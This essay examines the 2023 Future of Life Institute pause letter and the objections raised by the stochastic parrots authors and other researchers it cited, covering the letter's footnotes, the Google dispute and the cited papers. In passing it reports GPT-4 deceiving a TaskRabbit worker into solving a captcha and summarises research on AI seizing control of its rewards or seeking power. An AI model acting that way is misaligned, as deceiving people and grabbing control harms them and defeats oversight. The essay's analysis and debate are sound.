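# Objections to the 2023 AI pause letter from the ethics researchers it cited

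## The pause letter, its argument and its sources

*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, a 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute signed by scientists, executives and writers, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4 was then the newest large language model from the American company OpenAI. A large language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and so can produce text. The letter's first footnote listed twelve works as evidence that AI systems "can pose profound risks to society and humanity". One was a 2021 paper that described language models as "stochastic parrots". Within days its four listed authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily M. Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, published a statement against the letter. Another cited scholar, Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the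 University of Connecticut, objected to how the drafters had used her research.

OpenAI set off the rush that worried the signatories when it released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a language model, in November 2022. Rival companies hurried to bring out similar products. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 but did not disclose its size, training data or training method. In the same week, VentureBeat reported, Google offered outside programmers access to its PaLM model, Anthropic released Claude and Microsoft announced an AI assistant for its office software. A few days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was "a little bit scared" of the technology.

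The letter is dated 22 March 2023 and became public on 28 March, when somebody shared the text on social media before the Future of Life Institute (FLI) lifted its embargo. More than 1,100 people had signed by the time Fortune (2023) reported on it the next day, including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, head of the image-generation company Stability AI. By 5 May there were 27,565 signatures. Pranksters added a few of the early names, including Meta's chief AI scientist Yann LeCun and the Chinese president Xi Jinping, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, which cites a report by Vice. FLI then began verifying each new signatory.

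The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a nonprofit founded in 2014 that works to steer powerful technologies away from what it calls "extreme large-scale risks". Its president is Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The Musk Foundation gave FLI €3,531,696 in 2021 and was its largest listed donor that year, according to PC Gamer. It is less clear how much FLI depended on that money. One version of Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* describes the foundation as FLI's primary funder, while another describes it only as "a major donor". Tegmark told Reuters that Musk had no role in drafting the letter. FLI's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), dated 31 March, says that FLI staff wrote the letter in consultation with the heads of several AI nonprofits and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio of the University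 of Montreal and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. Everyone else first saw the letter when FLI asked them to sign. FLI has since taken a harder position. Harrison Dupré's *Steves Unite* reports on a later FLI statement in which hundreds of public figures called for a prohibition on building superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities.

FLI and its four critics come from different research communities. AI safety is research on keeping AI systems from causing serious harm; in this dispute the term mainly refers to work on FLI's concern, loss of control and catastrophe. AI ethics is research on harms from systems already in use, such as bias, surveillance and exploitation, and on who is responsible for them. The stochastic parrots paper appeared at the field's main conference, on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT). Scholars in the FAccT community study, among other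 things, biased algorithms that deny people healthcare and language models that worsen manipulation and misinformation.

Both sides also refer to existential risk and longtermism. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanent and drastic damage to humanity's future. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future, including the lives of people not yet born, is a key moral priority. A person can fear an existential catastrophe without being a longtermist, since one that came soon would kill people now alive. The four critics nonetheless described FLI as "a longtermist organization", in a passage that Axbom (2023) quoted on the day they published it. Journalists sometimes used the word even more loosely. According to a photo caption in Popular Science's *There’s a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*, longtermists think people must do "whatever is necessary"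 to reach a technological utopia, which goes well beyond the definition.

### The case for a pause

The letter began with the stakes, quoting the Asilomar AI Principles, which came out of a 2017 conference organised by FLI. They stated that advanced AI "could represent a profound change in the history of life on Earth". The letter argued that people should plan for such a change with matching care, but that nobody was doing so. Instead, it said, laboratories had entered "an out-of-control race" to build systems that nobody, including their makers, could "understand, predict, or reliably control".

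Much of the argument depends on that last phrase, "emergent capabilities", by which the drafters meant abilities that have sometimes appeared in larger models but not in smaller ones. Engineers create a language model by running a training process that adjusts billions of numbers, rather than by writing its behaviour line by line, and then test the finished model to find out what it can do. If a company cannot predict what its next model will be able to do, it cannot be sure the model will be safe. That is a reason to halt the training of new models, since halting only their sale would come too late to prevent a dangerous one from existing.

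The drafters then placed the burden of proof on the companies building AI. They argued that companies should develop powerful systems only when there is good reason for confidence that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable, and that this confidence must be stronger when the possible effects are greater. This reverses the usual practice in the software industry, where a firm releases a product and others have to show that it does harm. The drafters also wrote that decisions about whether to automate all jobs, "including the fulfilling ones", or to create nonhuman minds that might one day replace people "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". This argument is about democratic authority, and a reader can accept it without believing any particular forecast about AI.

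The drafters asked all the laboratories to pause together because any laboratory that paused alone would lose ground to the others, so even executives who would like to slow down have a reason to carry on. The Future of Life Institute wrote in its questions and answers that the companies' leaders probably wanted a pause themselves, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve the competitive pressure. The drafters therefore wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors", and they called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange the pause quickly. They also cited OpenAI's statement that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and to agree on limits to the growth of computing power, and replied that they agreed and that "that point is now".

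During the six months, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, and outside auditors would check that developers followed them. Work on existing systems would continue, to make them more accurate, transparent and robust. Governments would meanwhile build up regulation, for which the drafters listed measures. The proposal was narrower than its title suggests. FLI stressed that it would affect very few companies and no products already on the market. FLI also thought six months was too short for other countries to catch up.

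The proposal was loose about both its threshold and its length. The drafters gave no measure of "more powerful than GPT-4". FLI later suggested using the total computation in a training run as a proxy and applying the pause above a threshold, but OpenAI had not published that figure for GPT-4, so outsiders could not have said where GPT-4 lay. FLI also conceded that the governance work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months" and hoped that a pause would help to channel political will. But the drafters' own principle put the burden of proof on developers, so a company that still could not show its next system to be safe in the seventh month would have no better right to train it than in the first. That principle supports a pause with a condition for ending it. The words "at least" leave room for this, and the six months look more like a first stage.

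Supporters added two premises that the letter leaves mostly implicit. One, from FLI, was that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is possible and may come "sooner than many expected". FLI defined AGI as AI "competitive with humanity's best at almost any task", and pointed out that many leading scientists think it achievable, several companies have made it their stated goal, and no law of nature prevents it. These are decent grounds for thinking that AGI can be built, but much weaker evidence of when. FLI acknowledged that it might be wrong and based its case on what would follow if it were right.

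For readers who regarded AGI as hype, FLI also argued that systems were growing more powerful with no known upper bound, and that people could already misuse them or be harmed by them. It gave three examples. Researchers had shown in 2022 that a program for designing medicines could propose new biochemical weapons. OpenAI had documented a test in which GPT-4 tricked a worker on the errand site TaskRabbit into solving a captcha. And a man had killed himself after conversations with a chatbot. These cases show that AI can cause harm without AGI, but they are weaker support for this pause, because the drug-design program and the chatbot both ran on models far smaller than GPT-4, and the pause would not have covered models of that size.

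Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety in California, contributed the other premise. He was one of the researchers cited in the first footnote, and unlike Mitchell and Dori-Hacohen, he stood by the letter. He told Reuters it was sensible to consider "black swan" events, which seem unlikely but would be devastating. This reasoning uses expected loss, the probability of a disaster multiplied by its size. If a technology had a one per cent chance of killing a billion people, to use invented figures, the expected loss would be ten million lives. Half a year's delay seems a small sacrifice by comparison if it removes even a modest part of the danger.

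Hendrycks's premise makes the letter less dependent on FLI's. Someone who thinks AGI is unlikely to arrive soon can still want precautions against it, and showing that catastrophe is unlikely does not refute that position. But this kind of argument sets no minimum probability. People can imagine a remote disaster arising from almost any technology, and delay also does harm, for example by making medicines arrive later. The argument therefore needs some evidence that the probability is more than negligible and some reason to think that a pause would lower it. The drafters had little room for either in a two-page letter and left most of the evidence to the footnotes.

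### What the footnotes contain

The letter has five notes. The first cites twelve works in support of the opening claim about profound risks. They are listed alphabetically by author, which is the only reason the stochastic parrots paper, by Bender and others, comes first.

Four of the twelve deal with AI systems that existed at the time or were expected soon. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, by Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), examined the costs and harms of ever larger language models. Laura Weidinger and colleagues catalogued the ethical and social harms of such models, and Tyna Eloundou and colleagues estimated how much they could affect jobs in the United States. Benjamin Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argued that present-day AI could add to existential risk by influencing how people make decisions about other dangers, such as nuclear war and climate change, and so making those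 dangers worse.

Seven are about losing control of systems more capable than any that existed in 2023:

- Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a philosopher's book on what might happen once machines surpass human intelligence.
- Russell's *Human Compatible*, which traces the danger to machines that pursue a fixed objective and proposes machines that remain uncertain about what people want.
- Tegmark's *Life 3.0*, a book for general readers on the long-run future of life with AI.
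- Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which breaks the argument for catastrophe into separate premises and puts a probability on each.
- A paper by Michael Cohen and colleagues on why an advanced system that learns from rewards might seize control of the process that delivers them.
- Richard Ngo's paper on how the current method of training, deep learning, could produce systems whose goals conflict with human interests.
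- A paper by Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika on how AI researchers can assess the effect of their own work on existential risk.

The twelfth, Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem*, belongs to both groups, since it starts with bias in systems already in use and goes on to the difficulty of giving more capable machines the right goals. The list therefore has about twice as many works on future systems as on current ones. It also slightly favours people involved in the letter, with works by Tegmark, who runs FLI, and Russell, who advised on the text.

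The second footnote cites press interviews with Altman and with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI company DeepMind, to support the statement that "top AI labs" acknowledge the risks. The third matters more to the argument because it is the only support for the claim that current systems were "becoming human-competitive at general tasks". It cites two papers on GPT-4, OpenAI's own technical report and *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. *Sparks* describes early experiments with the model by Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft. Microsoft was OpenAI's main financial backer, so the evidence for what GPT-4 could do came from two companies with a financial stake in it. Almost no one else had had time to study the model, which had been public for eight days on the letter's date.

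The fourth footnote concerns the standard of proof. The drafters wanted protocols that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", and claimed "ample legal precedent" for this. Their example is a principle of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) that AI systems must not "pose unreasonable safety risk". That is a lower standard, since a car poses no unreasonable risk if its maker has taken proper care, yet nobody could call it safe beyond a reasonable doubt. The OECD principle supports regulating AI for safety, but not requiring the near-certainty that the drafters asked for.

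The letter's fifth note lists technologies with potentially catastrophic effects on which society had "hit pause", namely human cloning, changes to the human germline (DNA that a person's descendants would inherit), gain-of-function research (making a virus or other pathogen more dangerous in order to study it) and eugenics. Eugenics is a poor example of stopping in time, because governments practised it for decades, through forced sterilisation among other means, before they gave it up. FLI offered a better precedent on its questions-and-answers page. In the 1970s biologists voluntarily halted certain experiments that spliced together DNA from different organisms, and at a 1975 conference at Asilomar in California they agreed on rules for resuming the work. Research flourished afterwards. The comparison is limited, however, because the biologists were suspending experiments in their own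 field, whereas most of the people who signed the pause letter were asking others to stop.

### The four critics and the dispute at Google

Gebru is a computer scientist who co-founded Black in AI, a group for Black researchers in the field. According to MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020), she was best known before the dispute for her part in a study that found facial recognition less accurate for women and people of colour. She and Mitchell, another computer scientist, led Google's AI ethics team. By the time of the letter, Mitchell had become chief ethical scientist at the AI company Hugging Face. Bender is a professor of linguistics at the University of Washington, where McMillan-Major was a doctoral student in computational linguistics.

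The paper that Bender and Gebru wrote together grew out of private Twitter messages between them in 2020. Bender (2022) gives a participant's chronology in the lecture slides *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*. Seven people wrote the paper, five of them at Google. It passed Google's publication approval process, and the group submitted it to the FAccT conference in October. In late November, Google asked Gebru to retract the paper or remove the Google employees' names. She asked for the specific objections and protested at the company's treatment of her and her team. Her employment at Google ended on 2 December.

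Google disputed much of this. Jeff Dean, the head of its AI research, told staff that the group had submitted the paper without waiting for internal review, and that the paper ignored recent work on reducing bias and energy use. Google also insisted that Gebru had resigned, while she said publicly that it had fired her. Fortune (2021) was still reporting the disagreement months later. In the emails behind both accounts, Gebru set conditions and offered to discuss a leaving date if Google refused them, and Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. By 15 December, more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a petition against her dismissal, according to MIT Technology Review (2020).

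Mitchell then criticised Google publicly and, according to a source cited in Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021), searched its internal correspondence for evidence of discrimination against Gebru. Google locked her out of her email in January and fired her on 19 February 2021. According to Engadget's *Google has fired another AI ethics leader*, Google said she had broken its code of conduct and security rules by removing confidential documents and other employees' private data.

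Mitchell was still a Google employee when the final version of the paper was due on 22 January 2021, and Google still would not let its staff put their names on it. The byline lists her as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", of "The Aether", and omits the other three Google employees, Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson. Bender and colleagues state in the acknowledgments that seven authors did the work and that an employer required some of them to remove their names. FLI's drafters copied the byline, so the pause letter also cites "Shmitchell".

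Gebru launched the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) on 2 December 2021, a year to the day after she left Google. DAIR has researchers, organisers and activists in North America, Europe and Africa, and describes its work as "uncovering and mitigating the harms of current AI systems". The four were discussing the new language models in public before FLI's letter appeared. On 17 March 2023, three days after the release of GPT-4, they held DAIR's *Stochastic Parrots Day*, an online event where they and their guests reviewed what had happened since the paper. They said that many of the harms it described had come about, along with some they had not foreseen. VentureBeat reported that Gebru told the audience she had not anticipated how many workers companies would need to filter toxic text.

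Two weeks later, on 31 March, the four published their answer to FLI through DAIR as *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. The title includes "listed" because three colleagues who co-wrote the paper could not sign the paper.

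## The reply by the authors of the stochastic parrots paper

The four critics and the letter's drafters agreed that AI was dangerous but disagreed about what the danger was and who was causing it. In a two-sentence summary of the critics' position above the statement, DAIR said that the harms "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems" and that regulators should focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. The summary does not mention how powerful a system is, which was the only thing that would have decided whether the pause applied to it.

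### The statement step by step

Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) began by noting that the letter had more than 2,000 signatories by then, including Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and Musk, one of the richest men in the world. They then agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, which they had proposed themselves in 2021, such as "provenance and watermarking systems to help distinguish real from synthetic" media (quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*). A provenance system records where a picture or a text came from, and a watermark is a hidden signal in a program's output that other software can detect.

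These proposals, the four wrote, "are overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype". The critics use "AI hype" for claims that exaggerate what AI systems can do or will soon do. Their examples were the letter's phrases "powerful digital minds" and "human-competitive intelligence". In 2021 they had used the term "stochastic parrot" for a program that joins sequences of words by probability, without reference to their meaning. If that description is right, it is false to call such a program a "digital mind".

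They also attributed the exaggeration to longtermism, which they called a dangerous ideology that focuses on hypothetical risks like those in the letter and ignores the actual harm done by systems already in use. They linked FLI to a vision of technologically enhanced "posthumans", colonies in space and trillions of digital people, and said that a letter like this from FLI did not surprise them. They were dismayed, however, by how many computing professionals had signed it and how favourably the press had covered it. Most of the statement does not depend on whether longtermism really lay behind the letter, because the letter could have omitted important harms whatever its drafters' motives were.

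Gebru and colleagues named three such harms, in a list that PC Gamer reproduces:

- "worker exploitation and massive data theft" in making products that profit a handful of entities. The workers include people who do data work, the paid labelling, rating and filtering of material that companies use to train and moderate AI systems.
- An explosion of synthetic media, meaning text, images and sound that machines produce. The four wrote that it "reproduces systems of oppression and endangers our information ecosystem". A model that learns from prejudiced text can repeat the prejudice, and convincing fakes make it harder to know what to believe. PC Gamer's example was a fake picture of Pope Francis in a fashionable coat.
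- "the concentration of power in the hands of a few people", which makes social inequality worse.

The four overstated their case when they said the letter dealt with none of these harms. Its drafters asked whether people should "let machines flood our information channels with propaganda and untruth", which is close to the complaint about synthetic media. The drafters also objected to leaving decisions to "unelected tech leaders", which is a complaint about concentrated power. But they presented both as choices still to be made, while the four were describing what companies had already done. The letter contains nothing about exploited workers or data that companies took without permission.

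Gebru and colleagues also argued that anthropomorphising a machine, or describing it as if it were a person, deceives people "into thinking that there is a sentient being behind the synthetic media". They argued that people then trust what ChatGPT produces without checking it, and treat the program as the one that acted when something goes wrong. "Accountability properly lies not with the artefacts but with their builders," the four wrote, in a sentence that Reuters quoted.

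Some of the letter's wording supports the critics. The phrases "AI-caused harm" and disruptions "that AI will cause" leave out the companies that decide to release AI. But the drafters addressed their demands to the laboratories and asked for legal liability, so they were hardly excusing the builders. Believing that a thing has a will of its own doesn't usually excuse whoever is in charge of it, either. The owner of a dangerous dog is responsible for its bites, and the law is often stricter with an owner who knew it was dangerous. The objection about misplaced trust applies better to advertisements for AI than to this letter. The letter is unlikely to have made anyone trust chatbots more, since the drafters warned that not even the makers could "reliably control" them.

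The four wanted regulation that enforces transparency. People should always be able to tell when they encounter synthetic media, and companies should have to document and disclose their training data and model designs. Companies should also be responsible for making their tools safe and for what those tools produce. The letter's drafters also put the burden of safety on developers, but they wanted proof of safety before a company trained its next model, whereas the four were mainly concerned with products that people were already using.

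They also agreed that decisions about AI should not belong to unelected technology leaders, but added another group, academics enjoying an "AI summer" with close financial ties to Silicon Valley. The drafters had used that phrase for a period in which everyone reaps the benefits of existing AI. In the field it also means a boom in funding and enthusiasm, and the four used this sense against the letter, many of whose best-known signatories were professors of computer science. Mitchell worked for an AI company herself, but the four were not asking for people like themselves to decide. They wanted a say for those most affected:

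- immigrants who face "digital border walls"
- women whom authorities force to wear particular clothes, which the Portuguese translator of the statement takes to mean the hijab in Iran
- workers who develop post-traumatic stress disorder from filtering the output of generative systems
- artists whose work companies take for profit
- gig workers who struggle to pay their bills.

A pause on training larger models would do little for most of these people. Border controls and the policing of dress involve surveillance rather than chatbots, and the artists' work was already in the training data. The four researchers were writing about an industry and its customers, including governments, which is a much wider subject than the class of future models the letter addressed.

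The last part of the statement is about who controls the future. The four read the letter as telling people to "adapt" to a technological future that was already fixed. They refused to "adjust to the priorities of a few privileged individuals" and wrote that "we should be building machines that work for us". They called the race between the laboratories "a set of decisions driven by the profit motive", not a preordained path "where our only choice is how fast to run". This was their sharpest criticism of a pause itself, because a pause changes the speed of development but can let the companies keep choosing its direction.

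This reading is a little unfair to the drafters, who wrote that a pause would "give society a chance to adapt", which describes an opportunity rather than a duty. They also asked whether people should develop nonhuman minds at all, a question that makes no sense if the future is fixed. But they also wrote that AI "will cause" "dramatic economic and political disruptions", and proposed institutions for coping with them. Someone who thinks that companies choose to cause such disruptions would be more likely to ask for rules to prevent them.

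### The footnote on eugenics

The statement's only note concerns eugenics, the attempt to improve a population's heredity by controlling who has children. The drafters' fifth footnote had listed it among the paused technologies "with potentially catastrophic effects". Gebru and colleagues replied that eugenics is a real and harmful practice that has roots in the nineteenth century and continues today. On their account, the drafters' sentence is wrong about eugenics because its effects were never merely potential and society has not fully stopped it.

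The four attached this note to their sentence about the "potentially catastrophic" future described in the letter. The letter had applied those words to older technologies, but its next sentence, "We can do so here", put AI in the same class, so the four did not distort its meaning. The note also gave them a small example of their main complaint, because the letter had listed grave harm done by powerful people to identifiable victims among things that might go wrong.

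The drafters listed eugenics as something that society was right to stop, so the wording does not show that they thought lightly of it. "Potentially catastrophic" suits the footnote's other three examples much better, and they most likely added eugenics without checking it against the sentence. But it was a bad subject to be careless about. Popular Science reported that critics of longtermism traced longtermism's historical roots to the eugenics movement, though the statement's note does not make that claim. Gebru was also working on a related question, and said at Truthdig's live event *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* that when she proposed a joint paper on the subject, her main interest was "the eugenics angle of the whole AGI movement".

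### Facts and values in the argument

The four wrote a public statement and did not set out their reasoning formally. It can be put as follows, with one premise (the seventh) that they left unstated:

1. Companies that build and deploy AI systems are already harming people, through exploited labour, taken data, synthetic media and concentrated power. (Factual)
2. These harms result from decisions that people make for profit and could make differently. (Factual)
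3. The "powerful digital minds" of the letter are imaginary. (Factual)
4. Talk of such minds draws attention away from present harms and blame away from the companies. (Factual)
5. Whoever builds and deploys a product should answer for what it does. (Moral)
6. The people whom AI systems affect most should have a say in decisions about them. (Moral)
7. Harm that people are suffering now has a stronger claim on regulators than harm that may never happen. (Moral)
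8. Therefore regulators should make companies transparent, accountable and fair to workers, and should not build policy around imagined minds. (Conclusion)

The reply's conclusion recommends rules on disclosure, liability and labour, and rejects policy aimed at more powerful AI. The rules are justified if companies are doing harm by choice and should answer for it. A person who expects superintelligence within five years can accept all of that and still want a pause. Rejecting policy aimed at more powerful AI is justified only if the danger is imaginary, or if present suffering should come first and regulators' attention is too limited to deal with both.

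Hendrycks had defended the letter by pointing to events that seem unlikely but would be devastating. Nobody needs to take precautions against an impossible event, however terrible, but precautions against an unlikely one can be worthwhile, so calling the risk hypothetical does not answer him. Governments often regulate against hypothetical harms, for example by licensing nuclear reactors to reduce the risk of a meltdown. So the four needed the stronger claim that no such minds existed and no company was on the way to building one. Because that is a claim about technology rather than a moral premise, later models could prove it wrong.

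*Measuring the Machine* (2026) found that virtually all critics of the pause letter and a later letter from the Center for AI Safety thought the letters failed to deal adequately with current "sociotechnical" issues, meaning problems that come from a technology and its social setting together. But agreement that these problems matter is not evidence that warnings of catastrophe make them worse, and the statement contains no data on that point.

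The reply does not directly argue that a pause would do damage. The four researchers objected to the letter's reasons, language and omissions, but Fox Business quotes them agreeing that "it is indeed time to act". They wanted action against the "very real and very present exploitative practices" of companies that claimed to be building digital minds. A government could have adopted both their programme and the six-month pause.

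### Bender's line-by-line commentary

Earlier that week Bender had gone through the letter almost sentence by sentence on social media. Her tone was much rougher than the joint statement's, and NDTV reported that she called the letter a "hot mess" that was "just dripping with AI hype". Her commentary is still the better guide to what the critics accepted, because she said which individual words and proposals she could support.

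| In the letter | Bender's response |
|---|---|
| Laboratories are in "an out-of-control race" | True, but nobody has developed a "digital mind" or is in the process of doing so |
| Nobody can "understand" the systems | Open questions remain about how neural networks turn inputs into outputs, but researchers could study them far better if companies disclosed their data, designs and training methods |
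| Nobody can "reliably control" them | The makers could, by not offering them to the public as an easy source of information |
| Make AI more accurate, transparent and interpretable | Agreed |
| Make AI "aligned" and "loyal" | Rejected: she associated "aligned" with fantasies about AGI, and "loyal" with sentient beings |
| Provenance and watermarking | Agreed: regulation should require them, and synthetic text, images and voices should always be obvious |
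| Liability for "AI-caused harm" | Agreed, provided that people and corporations are liable |
| Public funding for technical AI safety research | Agreed on public funding, but she would give priority to fields outside computer science that study the effects of these systems |

In her answer about control, Bender used the word differently from the letter's drafters. They meant that engineers cannot reliably predict or steer what a model does, while she meant that a company can decide whether to release it. Both claims can be true, and a company that cannot steer a model has all the more reason not to release it. A pause would apply the same restraint earlier, before the company trains the model.

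Bender did not reject the pause. She compared it to a truce among the laboratories and wondered whether people who believed they were building AI might accept it in that form. She also pointed out that she and her colleagues had warned against rushing to build ever larger language models in a paper written in late 2020. She said they were worried about concentrated power, the reproduction of oppression, damage to the information ecosystem and damage to the natural environment through heavy energy use, and never about the models being too powerful. The joint statement's list of harms omits the environmental damage.

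Bender had mixed views of the drafters' four questions about the future. She was glad that they had asked about propaganda and untruth. She called the others, about automating all jobs, developing nonhuman minds and losing control of civilisation, "unhinged", a word that Reuters picked up, and she thought they helped AI companies to sell their products. A letter asking companies to stop work can still promote them, whatever FLI intended, because newspapers that repeat the phrase "human-competitive intelligence" give them free publicity. It is harder to see why the question about jobs belongs with the other two. Employers can replace workers with poor software as well as with good, and Bender herself treats AI as a threat to workers. *Media*, a list of her articles and interviews, includes *"AI" Hurts Consumers and Workers — and Isn't Intelligent*, a piece from August 2023 that she wrote with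 the sociologist Alex Hanna.

She also dismissed the evidence, calling the *Sparks* paper speculative fiction and OpenAI's technical report advertising copy. She advised policymakers to ignore people who feared that they were building something too powerful and to listen to those who study how companies and governments use technology to gather power. She recommended five scholars, including Gebru, Ruha Benjamin and Safiya Noble, and two journalists, Karen Hao and Billy Perrigo. Noble's *Algorithms of Oppression* had also come up at Stochastic Parrots Day, the online event that Bender organised with Gebru and Mitchell earlier that month, and is listed second, after the stochastic parrots paper, in the *Stochastic Parrots Day Reading List* (2023). Perrigo is a less expected choice, because the Future of Life Institute had cited his interview with Hassabis in the letter.

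Bender has kept to this position but has since applied it to companies that describe their own products as a possible danger to humanity. In May 2026, Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* quoted her comments to the BBC, in which she called this "part of this pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" and said it drew attention away from environmental destruction and the exploitation of labour. The charge of self-interest is easier to make against a company selling the product than against FLI, which was asking companies to stop.

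### Gebru's and Mitchell's remarks

Gebru first objected to the letter's footnote citing her own work. In a tweet of 30 March that ForkLog reproduced, she wrote that a main point of the stochastic parrots paper was that one of the biggest harms of large language models comes from "CLAIMING" that they have human-competitive intelligence. The drafters made that claim in the sentence that cites the paper. She added, "They basically say the opposite of what we say and cite our paper?" Her complaint concerns harm as well as citation, because if exaggeration misleads and injures people, a letter that exaggerates in order to warn them adds to the problem.

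Mitchell complained to Reuters that the drafters had taken many "questionable ideas as a given" and so put forward priorities and a narrative about AI that benefited FLI's supporters. She did not say which supporters, or how they would benefit. Many people suspected Musk, who had given FLI $10 million in 2015 and was one of its external advisers, according to Fox Business. He had co-founded OpenAI and left on poor terms in 2018. Tegmark called the idea that Musk was trying to slow down a competitor "quite hilarious" and said, "This is not about one company."

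Mitchell's best-known remark was that "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." People who have never been refused a job or misidentified to the police by a biased system can easily regard bias as a secondary problem. Her point explains how able and well-meaning people could leave such harms out of a letter about the dangers of AI. It gives no reason to think the dangers they included are small, and a catastrophe would also hurt people with little power.

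FLI answered that it had never ignored present harms. Tegmark told Reuters that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously. On its question-and-answer page, which its staff offered to Fox Business in place of a comment, FLI acknowledged discrimination, misinformation, concentrated economic power, effects on labour and environmental damage, and thanked the scholars who had brought them to light. This list was fuller than the four critics' own. But the critics had objected to the letter, and FLI published the list three days after the letter became public, on a page that far fewer people would read.

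Mitchell also told Reuters that it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT4". Unlike most of the criticisms, this one does not depend on a view about longtermism, present harms or the nature of language models. Supporters of the pause have as much reason to raise it as opponents, since nobody can verify that laboratories are respecting an undefined limit. It also gives supporters a reason to back the four researchers' main demand. If governments had required OpenAI to disclose how it built and trained GPT-4, the letter's drafters would have had figures they could use to define their threshold.

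## Whether the letter misused the research it cited

The pause letter cites the two papers whose authors complained only in its first footnote, which is attached to a single sentence. In that sentence, the drafters at the Future of Life Institute wrote that "extensive research" had shown that AI systems "with human-competitive intelligence" could pose "profound risks" to humanity and society. They neither quoted the papers nor described their contents, so the dispute is about whether the research shows what they claimed, not whether they misquoted it.

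### The stochastic parrots paper

When Bender and colleagues wrote their paper, language models were growing very quickly. Google's BERT had 340 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and learned from 16 gigabytes of text. Switch-C, which Google introduced in early 2021, had 1.57 trillion parameters and learned from 745 gigabytes. Bender and colleagues asked whether anyone needed ever larger models, what burdens those models imposed, and on whom.

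Bender and colleagues first discussed energy use. They cited an estimate by Emma Strubell and colleagues that one procedure for training a language-processing model emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while an average person is responsible for about 5 tonnes a year. The procedure included an architecture search, in which a program tries many designs to find the best one, so the figure is far higher than the emissions from training one finished model once. They also cited an estimate that training a basic version of BERT took about as much energy as a flight across the United States. But their main point was about fairness. They asked why people in the Maldives, which may be under water by 2100, should bear the environmental harm from larger English models when nobody was building comparable ones in Dhivehi, the language spoken there.

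The next problem was the training data. OpenAI had collected the text for GPT-2, an ancestor of GPT-4, by following links posted on the discussion site Reddit. In 2016, 67% of Reddit's American users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Surveys of Wikipedia's contributors found that only 8.8 to 15% were women or girls. Filtering could make the imbalance worse. The developers of one large dataset threw out every page that contained any of about 400 words, mostly sexual ones, which removed pornography but also pages written by and for LGBTQ people. Much unpleasant material still got through. Researchers who examined GPT-2's data found 272,000 documents from unreliable news sites and 63,000 from forums that Reddit had banned.

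A model trained on such text picks up its prejudices, and people who read the model's output may pick them up too. Developers will find this hard to correct if they have gathered more text than they can document, which Bender and colleagues called "documentation debt". They recommended that developers budget for documentation at the start of a project and collect only as much text as they could document.

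"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" calls language models parrots because, it argues, their training text gives them no access to what the words are about. People understand language by working out what a speaker intends, and they do this automatically, even when there is no speaker. So readers supply the meaning themselves and then credit the model with it. The more fluent the text, the easier it is to make this mistake.

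Bender and colleagues gave several examples of the harm that could follow. Extremists could use a language model to fill a message board with plausible posts to make a new recruit feel surrounded by like-minded people. Israeli police had already arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's translation software turned his Arabic "good morning" into the Hebrew for "attack them". DAIR later added the case of an engineer who claimed chatbots were sentient.

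Bender and colleagues also thought that the field was wasting its effort. About 26% of the papers they sampled from three leading conferences since 2018 cited BERT, and many researchers were competing for high scores on tests of language understanding. But others had shown, by removing accidental cues from the test questions, that the models were relying on those cues. Bender and colleagues concluded that the models did "no actual language understanding", and that better scores might not bring the field closer to a machine that did understand. They wanted teams to hold "pre-mortems" before building a model, in which members imagine that the project has failed and work out why.

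The best support for FLI's use of the paper is in its final paragraph. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" warns there that applications designed to "believably mimic humans bring risk of extreme harms", which is at least as strong as the letter's phrase "profound risks". However, the warning is about convincing imitation of a person, which a program can achieve without being anywhere near as intelligent as one.

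### How present-day AI could contribute to catastrophe

In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) tried to connect researchers who studied existential risk from AI with those who studied its present harms. The first group mostly wrote about machines at least as capable as humans, and the second rarely asked whether present harms could threaten humanity as a whole.

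The connection they proposed was the "existential risk factor", a term from the philosopher Toby Ord. A risk factor may not be an existential catastrophe itself, but it makes one more likely or leaves people less able to respond. A war between great powers is the usual example, because it could lead to the use of nuclear or biological weapons. The two authors limited themselves to AI that already existed or that developers had a clear path to building and releasing. One of their causal paths runs from social media to climate change:

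1. Search and social media companies earn their money from advertising, so they train their recommendation systems to hold people's attention.
2. Material that makes people angry holds attention well, as does material that fits what they already believe, so the systems show them more of both.
3. People become more polarised, and false claims about the climate spread more easily.
4. Elected representatives become less willing to compromise, and legislatures find it harder to pass the laws they need to deal with the problem.
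5. A climate catastrophe becomes more likely.

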